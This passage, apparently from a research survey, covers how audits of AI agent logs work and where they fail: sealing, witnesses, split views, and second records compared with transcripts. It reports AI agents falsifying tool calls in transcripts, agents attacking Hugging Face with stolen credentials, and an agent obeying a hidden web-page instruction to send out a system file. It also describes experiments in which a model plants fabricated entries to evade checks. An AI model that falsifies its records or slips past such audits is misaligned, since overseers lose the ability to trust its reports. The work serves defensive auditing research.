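An operator who holds the only copy of a log can rebuild a Merkle tree as easily as a hash chain. The auditor therefore needs to learn from someone else what the root hash was before the operator had a reason to change anything. A witness can provide this hash because it keeps dated copies of the log's latest hash, and it never needs to see the entries.

In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a way to date a digital document without having to trust the dating service. The customer sends only a hash, and the service links each certificate to earlier ones so that it cannot insert a backdated certificate later. In RFC 3161, the timestamp protocol now in common use, an authority signs the hash together with the time.

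A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain moment, but not that it is as old as the dates inside it. If a witness copies the log every midnight, the operator has until then to remove an email sent at nine that morning, and the sealed log will look normal. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) suggests that a high-risk robot might lodge its latest hash with an outside service after every privileged action, and a low-risk simulator only at the end of each task. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) reports from industrial use that lodging hashes in batches makes this step 10 to 100 times cheaper, but batching also gives the operator longer to edit records freely.

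### Two auditors, two logs

A dishonest operator can mislead a regulator without rewriting a log. It can keep two logs from the beginning, one with the embarrassing entries and one without, and show the first to its own engineers and the second to the regulator. Researchers call this a split view. Each log has a valid chain, valid signatures and a root that matches its entries.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a design for hardware test results, notes that a Merkle root alone does not prevent a regulator and engineers from being shown different logs. Having witnesses sign the root defends against this. Before signing, a witness asks for a consistency proof that the new root extends the last one it signed. Once an honest witness has signed a root from one log after the two diverge, it will not sign later roots from the other, because they cannot extend the root it signed. A reader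 who insists on signatures from several witnesses is safe unless enough of them collude. Auditors can also compare the roots they received, if they know about each other.

According to *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable transcripts, two incompatible histories in an ordinary log usually indicate cheating, but a conversation with a language model can branch for legitimate reasons, such as when a user edits an earlier message. *VCT* therefore gives each branch its own place in the tree. An auditor of a chatbot has to check whether a second version is a recorded branch before treating it as evidence of fraud.

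Kao proves a property called "non-equivocation", meaning that two different sequences of entries cannot end in the same hash. This does not prevent split views, although the name suggests it does. An operator can keep two logs with different final hashes, and only somebody who sees both hashes will notice.

How much a sealed log proves also depends on who runs the sealing service. *Agent Flight Recorder* points out that AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's log service for its cloud, seals its logs with hashes but requires users to trust Amazon as the operator. This is reasonable when an Amazon customer is under audit, but not when the dispute is with Amazon.

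| What happened to the log | Hash chain alone | Chain signed by the operator | Signed chain with a witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits an old entry and leaves the rest alone | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| An intruder without the key rebuilds the chain | Hidden | Detectable | Detectable |
| The operator rebuilds and re-signs it after the witness took a copy | Hidden | Hidden | Detectable |
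| The operator shows two auditors different logs | Hidden unless they compare | Hidden unless they compare | Detectable if both ask the witness |
| The operator edits entries before the witness's next copy | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| The software never wrote the entry | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

### Cost and current designs

Sealing AI logs now takes too little computing time to be a serious objection. AuditWeave takes about 22 microseconds to record an event, which is 93 times as long as adding it to a plain list but usually no more than a thousandth of the time a language model call takes. It checked a log of 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds. Kao's prototype, which also signs every record, took 28.4 microseconds per event on one processor core with synthetic data. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a Merkle design for small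 devices that handled more than 130,000 entries a second in under 5 MB of memory.

The outside witness tends to be missing. AuditWeave has none, Kao leaves outside services for others to supply, and *NovaFabric* lists witness signing as an experimental feature. A developer can add a hash chain in an afternoon, but a witness requires an arrangement with another organisation, which must keep the hashes for years and give them directly to auditors.

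Privacy law may give people a right to have their data deleted, but an entry cannot be removed from a sealed log without detection. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) suggests putting only hashes of personal data in the log and storing the data elsewhere, so that the operator can delete the data without breaking the seal. An auditor can then tell from the hash that a record once existed, but cannot read it or tell whether the operator deleted it at a customer's request or for its own benefit.

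Kamimura's text is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. It expires in January 2027 and has no official standing. It also wrongly lists tamper-evident storage among the requirements of Article 12 of the EU's AI Act.

### What the AuthGuard-R proof guarantees

Chepuri and Srivastava state more exactly than most what a hash chain protects against. Their system, AuthGuard-R, is a gate that checks whether a robot's next action falls within a task that a person signed, and it records each decision in a hash chain. Their security model is a game that starts with a valid log whose final hash an outside party already holds. The adversary gets the whole log and may change, delete, insert or reorder records, or cut the log short. The adversary wins if the altered log still matches the outside party's hash.

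An adversary with realistic computing power has a provably negligible chance of altering a hash-chained log without changing its final hash. At the first altered record, the altered chain and the original have different inputs. If both chains still end in the same hash, then at some point two different inputs must have produced the same output, a collision that a good hash function makes infeasible to find. Cutting records off the end also changes the final hash.

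The game begins after the log exists, so it covers nothing earlier. Chepuri and Srivastava write that it does not guarantee that every event was logged, and that they assume the gate creates its records correctly. Their experiments tested whether the gate blocks forbidden actions. It rejected all 109 that the robot's AI planners proposed under attack, but this is not evidence about the log.

### Three verdicts

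All these guarantees cover only entries that exist. To work out what this means for an audit, Zhao starts with the claim being tested, which is auditable only if someone has fixed four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

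The claim "a person approves every external email" names no period and no record. For the firm with the document agent, Zhao replaces it with the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. This policy requires a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. One grant may cover a batch of documents for the same recipient.

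The audit can then end in one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one relevant action broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete.
- **Undecidable:** neither of the above. The auditor names the record that would have settled the matter.

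Zhao takes the March claim through five states of the evidence.

| What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's configuration only | Undecidable for the whole of March |
| First email: the agent, authorization server and mail gateway logs agree | This email complied, but the others remain open |
| Second email: a confirmation in the chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete server log | Violation, so the March claim is contradicted |
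| Third email: no grant on record, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| A further email in the gateway's log that the agent's signed log lacks | Undecidable for this email |

A positive finding on the first email alone took matching records from three separate writers. The authorization server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, for a particular recipient and attachment. The gateway recorded a delivery to that recipient at 10:02:15, and the hash it computed itself for the attachment matched.

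For the second email, somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. Zhao does not count this as approval, because the agent's interface wrote the record and no grant supports it. AIMS, an IETF working group's draft on agent identity, also does not count such confirmations as approval, but a draft creates no duty, and the policy violated here is the firm's own. The draft's minimum fields for audit records include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet that minimum and still be useless for checking P-7.

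### Why sealing cannot establish completeness

Zhao's pair of histories, with and without an unapproved email that the agent left out of its log, illustrates a general lemma. If two histories leave the same records and the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both, because "supported" would be wrong in one and "contradicted" in the other. (A sound rule is one that never returns either of those verdicts wrongly.)

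Zhao concludes that no sound rule can return "supported" if the audited party could always have done one more forbidden thing without changing any independent record.

Signatures, hash chains and a witness's copies all depend on the entries that the audited party submits. If the party omits an email, the hashes, signatures and copies are the same as they would be if the email had never existed. Zhao reports that a hash chain over one harness's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications that researchers had injected.

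Approvals have the same weakness. If only the agent records that a person approved an email, the records could be identical even if nobody approved it.

Kamimura's draft uses "completeness" in a different sense, so its claim of "cryptographic completeness" through Merkle proofs and numbered records only appears to contradict this. A consistency proof can show that nobody has removed an entry since an earlier Merkle root, and a jump from entry 41 to entry 43 shows that entry 42 is missing. But an event that was never logged has no number, so it leaves no gap. Auditors can therefore meet the draft's goal of proving they "have received all records" if that means all records in the log, but not if it means a record of everything the system did.

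A verdict of "contradicted" escapes this problem, because one proven exception makes the claim false in every history that fits the records.

### Testing the assumptions

Zhao's two main assumptions are that independent writers are accurate and that the audited party never invents actions. Both have failed in real systems. Microsoft's central security logs lost entries, and OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls in their transcripts.

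The negative results still hold if other writers are imperfect or the audited party invents things. Dropping an assumption adds possible histories, and a sound rule must be right in the new histories as well as the old ones. If no rule could establish completeness in the old histories, none can do so once more are added.

A verdict of "contradicted" is more fragile because it depends on the grant log being complete. If the server silently dropped one grant in a thousand and the agent sent 5,000 approved emails a month, an auditor who trusted the server would wrongly report about five violations a month. Zhao's definition requires a complete log, but someone still has to check that it is complete, and the server's own statement is weak evidence of that.

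Invented entries can also mislead an auditor about who sent an email. The gateway shows that the second email was sent from the agent's account, but people use that account too. The evidence that the agent sent it is the agent's own log entry, which is enough under Zhao's assumptions. If an agent can invent entries, though, it could log an employee's email as its own, and the auditor would blame the wrong party. A gateway that records which program connected to it would remove this doubt.

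Another assumption is that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. An agent that has obtained a person's login could approve its own grant, and even a correctly working server would record the approval as that person's. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, so this is plausible. Even a genuine approval does not show what the person understood when giving it, and according to Zhao, no record can.

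Zhao has not tested the method on real systems, and a trial with deliberately planted violations and deleted records is still to come.

### When signatures age

The proofs about seals also assume that nobody can forge a signature or find a hash collision. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

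The same day, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) discussed rumours about 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of methods that many signatures use. On 8 December, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the weakness is in one version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer. The companies' statement had not confirmed this. The weakness would matter for AI logs because Kao's prototype signs with an elliptic-curve scheme, and Chepuri and Srivastava name another, Ed25519, as a practical choice. It is unknown whether the weakness affects either scheme.

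If someone could forge such signatures, the greater risk would be an operator rebuilding its log and forging the signature of a witness, a timestamp authority or an authorization server to produce matching outside evidence. The operator's signature on its own log would lose little value as evidence against the operator, who can already re-sign the log. A witness that keeps the hashes in its own files and gives them directly to the auditor is less exposed, because the auditor can compare them without relying on a signature. The chains and trees depend on hash functions, and none of the reports identifies a weakness in those.

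The companies have restricted access to their methods, so few people can use them now. Those few include Anthropic and OpenAI, which outsiders may want to audit. An auditor of either company therefore has a particular reason to prefer hashes from a witness's own files.

Switching to a newer signature scheme helps, but newer schemes can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. *NovaFabric* has an experimental format that combines two kinds of signature and allows for later replacements. If a checker requires both signatures,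 a forger has to break both schemes.

Records that are already signed need a different treatment, which Dave Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described in 1993. While the old scheme is still sound, the record's keeper sends a hash of the record, its signature and its old timestamp to an authority that uses a stronger scheme, and receives a new timestamp. Suppose a hospital signs and timestamps a log in March 2026 and renews the timestamp in January 2027, and in 2029 somebody publishes a way to forge the original signatures. A forger could then produce a false log for March 2026 with a convincing signature and first timestamp, but could not obtain a timestamp dated January 2027 for it, so an auditor in 2031 can still accept the original.

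If the hash function itself is weakening, the keeper has to hash the full record again with a new function, which is possible only if the original entries still exist. This may never matter for logs that an operator deletes after the AI Act's six-month minimum, but it does for logs of irreversible harm, which the draft European standard would have providers keep for longer.

Renewal has to happen before anyone can forge the old signatures, and it is hard to know when forgery becomes possible. Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exactly when they made their discoveries, and they note that the weaknesses have always existed. A timestamp from January 2027 rules out forgeries made after that month, but not earlier forgeries by someone who already had the method in 2026.

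## Comparing a log with a record kept by someone else

An auditor has to compare a log with a second record to find entries that are missing or invented. Accountants call this reconciliation. As in their tests for completeness and occurrence, the auditor has to look up the second record's entries in the log to find missing ones, and the log's entries in the second record to find invented ones.

Suppose a transcript lists tool calls A, B and D, while a second record of the same run lists A, B and C. If the auditor looks for each entry of the second record in the transcript, they find that the transcript omits C. If they look for each entry of the transcript in the second record, they find that D has no counterpart. The harness may have invented D or rewritten C as D. The METR and Redwood investigators worked in the first direction when they traced message-board posts to transcripts. This showed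 them how much was missing, but it could not have exposed an invented tool call.

A log and an outside record rarely use the same format, so the auditor needs a rule for deciding when two entries match. Some genuine log entries have no counterpart because the other party had no way to record the event. A strict rule will flag these entries as false, but loosening it will let fabricated ones through.

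Comparing transcripts from repeated runs of an agent is no substitute for checking them against a separate record. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from each of 48 transcripts of runs on small synthetic accounting tasks. The transcripts of repeated runs still agreed perfectly, because they all lacked the same calls. A check for required tools flagged only 24 of the 48, since tools were optional in the other runs. Comparison with a second record, which the software made as each tool finished, flagged all 48 and none of the unaltered transcripts. But both records came from the same process, so an event that this process failed to capture would be missing from both.

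### PeerReview

Computer scientists had worked out much of this before AI agents existed. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks of computers that belong to different organisations, which may not trust each other.

When computer A sends a message to computer B, A first enters it in its own log, then sends it with a signed hash of the log so far. B logs the message too and replies with a signed hash of its own log. Each now holds proof that the other logged the message. If A later produces a log without it, that log will not match the signed hash B holds. B cannot invent a message from A either, because its entry for an incoming message has to include A's signed hash.

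PeerReview also assigns each computer a few others, called witnesses, to check it. Besides keeping hashes, the witnesses make sure that the computer keeps only one log, and they rerun its software on the logged inputs to see whether it produces the logged outputs. As long as either the computer or one of its witnesses works correctly, any misbehaviour that affects a correctly working computer is eventually traced to at least one of the computers involved, and correctly working computers are never wrongly exposed. With two witnesses per machine, file servers could handle only about a third as many requests, since each was also rechecking two others.

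Two of PeerReview's limits apply equally to AI audits. First, a faulty weather station can report a light breeze as a gale, and its log will look correct because nobody else measured the wind. Second, if computer B sees computer C break the rules but does not report it, a third computer that deals only with B cannot find out.

The rerunning step is hard to use with AI agents because it requires software that always gives the same output for the same input. Khatchadourian ran two models three times on each of 100 synthetic financial cases. On average, 94 to 95% of the runs reached the most common decision for their case, but only 45 to 52% followed the most common sequence of tool calls, inputs and results. The lowest possible figure is 33%, which would mean that no two runs of any case matched. A rerun would therefore often differ from an agent's record even if the record was accurate. *AUDITA*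 (2026), a design for systems of several AI agents, records the random seed and a hash of the model, which might help an auditor who has access to the model. Auditors without that access can only compare records.

### Where to keep a second record

An agent's activity passes through several points where somebody other than the harness could record it.

| Place | What a record there captures | What it misses |
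|---|---|---|
| Between harness and model | Prompts, replies and the tool results that the harness reports to the model | Results that never go back to the model; whether a reported result is true; calls by another route |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, network connections | The agent's reasons; what a remote service did with a request |
| Network gateway | Destinations and times of traffic, and its contents if the gateway can decrypt them | Anything that stays inside the machine |
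| Model provider | Requests received and replies sent | What the harness did with the replies; calls to other providers |
| Recipient of an action | The request that arrived and the response | Actions that went elsewhere, and everything that led to the request |

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that runs outside the agent and records both its decrypted traffic with the model and the operations its programs ask the operating system to perform. The software links the two records by timing, matching text and which program started which. In one test, a coding agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page to send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. The combined record showed the whole sequence, whereas a log of tool calls alone might show an ordinary build command, and a log of system operations alone would show the file leaving the machine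 but not why. Recording slowed the coding agent Claude Code by an average of 2.9% on three programming tasks. However, the recorder runs on the agent's machine, so an administrator could presumably switch it off.

The recipient of an action is further from the operator's control. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that any service an agent contacts should sign a receipt for what it received, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The agent and its operator cannot forge receipts because they do not have the service's key. Each receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds to compute and occupies less than half a kilobyte.

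An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a service can collude with the operator by signing false ones. The public log could also omit receipts, returning ten when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass every check. A more immediate problem is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026 while acknowledging that services have no particular reason to start issuing receipts.

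Some products and papers use "receipt" for something weaker. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs the receipts. The model cannot access the signing key, so the receipts expose its false claims of having made a tool call. They are not an independent check on the operator, who does have access to the key.

### What agent frameworks keep today

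*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far of second records for AI agents. The study first examined sixteen open-source frameworks, the software packages that supply an agent's harness. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three had a log that the framework only adds to, and the other thirteen had no such safeguard. One of the three also had a checksum, but the framework computes it.

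A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to cite a file and line for each one. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the last one partial credit. Human reviewers rechecked other properties of the frameworks but not these judgements, and their agreement with the model on those properties fell just short of the study's threshold. The survey left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

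Transcripts can be incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used framework for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When GPT-5.5 sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call contained an argument it does not accept. Of the 412 tool calls that the model made in 28 runs, 37 were missing from the transcripts, all but two of them because of these rejections. Nineteen of the 28 transcripts lacked at least one call.

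SWE-agent presumably never carried out the calls it refused, so an auditor would lose little information about what the agent did but could miss a forbidden attempt. The problem was largely specific to SWE-agent, which produced 31 of the 33 misleading transcripts that Dai and colleagues found among 365 unaltered ones from five frameworks.

To test whether a seal would help, they also added a hash chain to another framework, Aider, and made Aider write false transcripts. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a statement that the agent had rerun the tests and all of them had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 transcripts.

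### How well readers spot a false transcript

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader would notice such changes. They made 115 pairs of transcripts, each an original and a copy with one entry missing, invented or rewritten, for example so that a failed test appeared to pass. Three AI models and a panel of twenty volunteers judged the copies and originals separately, without knowing which was which.

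| Reader | Altered transcripts judged altered | Unaltered transcripts judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% detection rate is less impressive because Gemini also flags many true transcripts. If 10 transcripts in 100 were false, Gemini would flag about 46, and only 8 or 9 of those would be false. Claude would flag about 10, half of them correctly, and would miss the other 5 false ones.

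The researchers improved the alterations over five rounds, until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, could no longer identify the altered one significantly more often than chance. DeepSeek could still do so 61% of the time, slightly better than chance. Cruder tampering would be easier to spot. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so professional auditors might do better, as might newer models.

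In the Aider transcripts, detection depended on the kind of falsehood. When the researchers asked directly whether each transcript was faithful, Claude rejected all 14 with the invented sentence, probably because the sentence described a test run with no output. But it rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, so it could hardly distinguish the two. DeepSeek rejected honest transcripts more often than ones with a missing reply.

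The models were much better at diagnosing the software fault, which they identified from the transcript in 74 to 91% of runs. However, they overstated how much of their evidence was independent. Claude reported 87% of the passages it quoted as supported by something other than the agent's own words, but the true figure was 69%. The reported and true figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Auditors should therefore not accept an AI reader's statement that the evidence is independent, even if its diagnosis is right.

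### Testing a second record

Dai and colleagues kept their own second record in two places. A proxy, which is a program between the harness and the model, stored every request and reply. A recorder at the operating-system level logged each program that started and each file that changed. Another process copied the transcript while the harness was writing it, so that later edits would show.

The software compares the transcript with the second record by dividing the transcript into units, such as one piece of model text or one tool output, and looking for exact matches. The "query" reports units in the second record that are missing from the transcript, and the "reverse check" reports units in the transcript that are missing from the second record. Each framework needs 15 to 26 lines of code to divide up its transcripts, and most also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately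 adds.

| Test | Altered transcripts detected | Unaltered transcripts flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write false transcripts | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| First set of pairs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| New runs with a second model, each transcript read alone | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
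| New runs with a third model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more frameworks under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The last three tests are the most relevant because an auditor normally has one transcript and no original to compare it with. In the first of these, the two checks found 43 of 44 omissions, 38 of 43 inventions and all 28 rewrites. The 52 in the last row includes a correction made after the fact. The scoring program could not properly read one framework's database and at first found only three of its eight omissions, but it found all eight once the researchers had decoded the data.

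### The false alarms

The problem with the figure of 109 out of 115 is that the reverse check also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered transcripts, nearly a third, when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. It flagged just one after they added more exemptions, but by then they had read the transcripts.

Most of the 37 had the same cause. When a run ends, the harness saves the last tool's output but does not send it to the model, so the proxy has no copy and the reverse check wrongly flags the output as fabricated. The researchers had foreseen this for one framework and exempted its final outputs from the check. They later extended the exemption to two others.

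For the next test, the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the runs began, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered transcripts. This is much better evidence, though with only 84 transcripts the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3.5%. The rules were also strict enough to catch mismatches, since the reverse check flagged all 199 unaltered transcripts that the researchers compared with the second record of a different task.

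The exemption also lets some alterations go undetected. The checks missed two alterations in this test, and one of them changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run, where the exemption applied. That line may be one of the most important in the transcript for an auditor.

In these tests, an "unaltered" transcript is one that the researchers had not changed, though it could still be incomplete. The query flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered transcripts for missing entries, all of them tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. It also flagged 6 of 28 transcripts from another framework, Cline, which shortens long files when it saves them. These flags are correct, but an auditor would have to investigate each one before suspecting tampering.

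Dai and colleagues then gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the second record, and asked it to add an invented entry to each of 100 transcripts without being detected. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new text. In the other 35, it copied text that the model in the transcript had written elsewhere in the run. All 35 passed, because the reverse check tested only whether the text had ever appeared. A harness could use this method to repeat a genuine "the tests pass" message after a later test had failed. A stricter rule, under which each recorded passage can generally account for only one entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered Cline transcripts.

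The reverse check does not cover user messages, because the harness writes the prompts and nobody else records what the user typed. If a harness invented a user's approval, this method would not detect it.

### Copies held by the model provider

In these experiments, the second record was independent of the harness but not of the operator, whose administrators could have deleted or rewritten it. Dai and colleagues assume an honest operator. That assumption is reasonable for a company checking software it bought, but in many audits the operator is the audited party.

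The model provider may hold a copy that the operator cannot change. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls within 24 hours, and each matched their own record byte for byte. The two checks also gave the same results on both sets of records.

However, they requested each copy by its identifier. The match shows that the calls in their record were genuine, but it would not reveal a call that the operator had removed along with its identifier. To find such a call, an auditor would need the provider's own list of calls from the account, and even that list would leave out calls made through another account or another company.

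Provider copies may also be unavailable. For two frameworks that receive replies piece by piece, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. All of those copies matched the log, but the remaining calls could not be checked against an outside record. An auditor who arrives months later depends on how long the provider keeps its copies, and some customers may have asked it to keep none.

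### What was said and what was done

A record of model traffic contains whatever the harness sent the model, including anything false. To test this case, Dai and colleagues modified a framework so that it replaced failed test results with passes before they reached the model or the transcript. The transcript and the model traffic then agreed, but both recorded failed tests as passes.

The operating system's record exposed the substitution. When a program finishes, it returns an exit code, a number that is normally zero for success. In 11 of 14 runs, a test failed and the framework hid the failure, and in all 11 the exit code contradicted the transcript. The same check flagged none of 14 ordinary runs. Such a record would probably also have shown the real commands behind the tool calls that OpenAI's agents falsified in July.

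The agents repaired the software in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false results. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly concluded from the transcript alone that the fault remained. When it also received the second record, it changed its answer to say the fault was fixed. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how a second record can make a falsehood more convincing if the record's writer only copied what the harness reported.

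Exit codes show whether a program succeeded but not what it output, so they would not expose a harness that changed a figure when reporting a successful run. For actions outside the machine, such as a payment, the operating system can show that the agent sent a request, but only the bank can confirm whether any money moved.

### Collusion, scale and cost

Comparing two records helps detect falsification only if the parties who keep them would not falsify both in the same way. One company can easily control several of the places in the table above. A firm that sells a coding agent together with the model behind it writes both the transcript and the provider's copy, and if it also hosts the machines, it controls the operating system's record too. OpenAI was both operator and model provider when its agents attacked Hugging Face. In such cases, a comparison can still reveal bugs, or tampering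 by an agent or employee with access to only one system. But it is a weak check on the company itself, and an auditor would need records from the parties the agent acted on.

Dai and colleagues tested five frameworks on fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, in a sandbox they ran themselves. In the runs with fixed rules, the harness could reach the outside world only through the proxy. A business agent that browses the web, sends email and uses a dozen company systems has many more routes that the second record would need to cover, and a long run gives more chances for innocent mismatches. The results are good evidence that the comparison works when the second record covers every route, but they do not show how often a company could achieve that coverage.

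None of these studies tested a second record on a production AI system. Khatchadourian used synthetic cases, and Zheng and colleagues reported three timed tasks and three case studies. The closest test, of PeerReview, replayed one day's messages recorded in December 2005 from a real email service with 25 users.

Computing overhead is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The proxy in *Hearsay* delayed each call by about a millisecond. The second record needed only 1.08 times as much storage as the transcripts, but it took up 2.78 times as much because some frameworks rewrite the whole transcript at every step and the researchers kept each version.

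Privacy may be harder to deal with. A full second record copies every customer detail, password and piece of source code that passes through the agent, and its value as evidence depends on someone else holding it. Figuera's proposed receipts reduce this exposure by storing encrypted hashes of the request and response instead of their contents. The owner then needs the original request to make sense of the hash, and the unencrypted part of each receipt still reveals which service the agent contacted.

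## Audits that depend on answers and data supplied by the company

Many auditors have no second record to check the company's answers and data against. They send questions to a system through an interface, search a database the company runs, or analyse a file the company sends them. If the company can tell which questions come from an auditor, it can give the auditor better answers without changing how it treats everyone else.

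A company can often tell when it is being audited. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators have to notify a platform before they audit it. A social media company could run a lenient moderation model during the audit and return to a harsher, biased one afterwards. Even unannounced auditors may be easy to spot, for example if they use a research account or send thousands of questions copied from a well-known public dataset.

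### The scam ads that regulators searched for

In 2024, Japanese regulators were angry about scam ads on Meta's Facebook and Instagram, and the company feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters used internal documents to describe Meta's response in an investigation that Carrier Management (2025) reprinted.

Meta runs the Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Its staff realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams. The staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months,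 staff found fewer than 100 scam ads in one week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule.

Meta later used the method in other markets, including the United States, Europe and India, with a keyword list for each country "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that searches now show only active ads by default, and whenever an ad turns up in a new search, Meta checks it again for violations. An auditor who repeats a search may therefore find fewer scams partly because of the first search.

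Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading, since Meta removes them from its platforms too. He said that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone is right that the deletions were real, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the library listed ads falsely. But the search results could lead a regulator to underestimate how many scams remain. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches would find 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 1,000, the searches will find none, even though 9,000 scam ads are still running. A regulator could have noticed this by keeping some search terms secret and comparing their results with those of the usual terms.

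### The dataset with half the users missing

Companies also supply wrong data by mistake. Social Science One, a research consortium, gave academics access to a large Facebook dataset on links shared publicly at least 100 times, including how often users had viewed and clicked on each one. In September 2021, after researchers had worked with the data for about two years, Facebook admitted that the US figures left out everyone without a detectable political leaning. The data therefore covered only about half of Facebook's US users, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

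Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the dataset with Facebook's published figures on its most popular posts. Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, reported that some academics had lost months of work and that one apparently suspected sabotage. Facebook apologised, offered support and said the correction would take weeks. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) describes a conference call with 47 people.

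The error made Facebook look worse than it was, which fits poorly with the sabotage theory. *Addendum to: Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data, and the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 dropped from 10% to 7%.

The dataset left out links with fewer than 100 public shares. Researchers already knew about this limit, but it distorted the results more than the errors in the data did. People are more likely to share a fake story publicly than other links they see, so the dataset overstated fake news's share of clicks from Facebook. In a representative panel of internet users, that share was only 2.5%. Even a correct copy of the data would have misled an auditor who treated it as a sample of everything on Facebook.

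### The feed that changed during an experiment

Meta and a group of academics ran a randomised experiment on Facebook's news feed around the 2020 US election, from 24 September to 23 December. Some users saw posts in reverse chronological order while a control group kept the usual algorithm. Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in July 2023. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which suggested that the algorithm protected people from misinformation.

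But Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, which the *Science* article did not report. They estimate from a separate Meta dataset that the measures coincided with a fall of about 24% in untrustworthy sources' share of news views.

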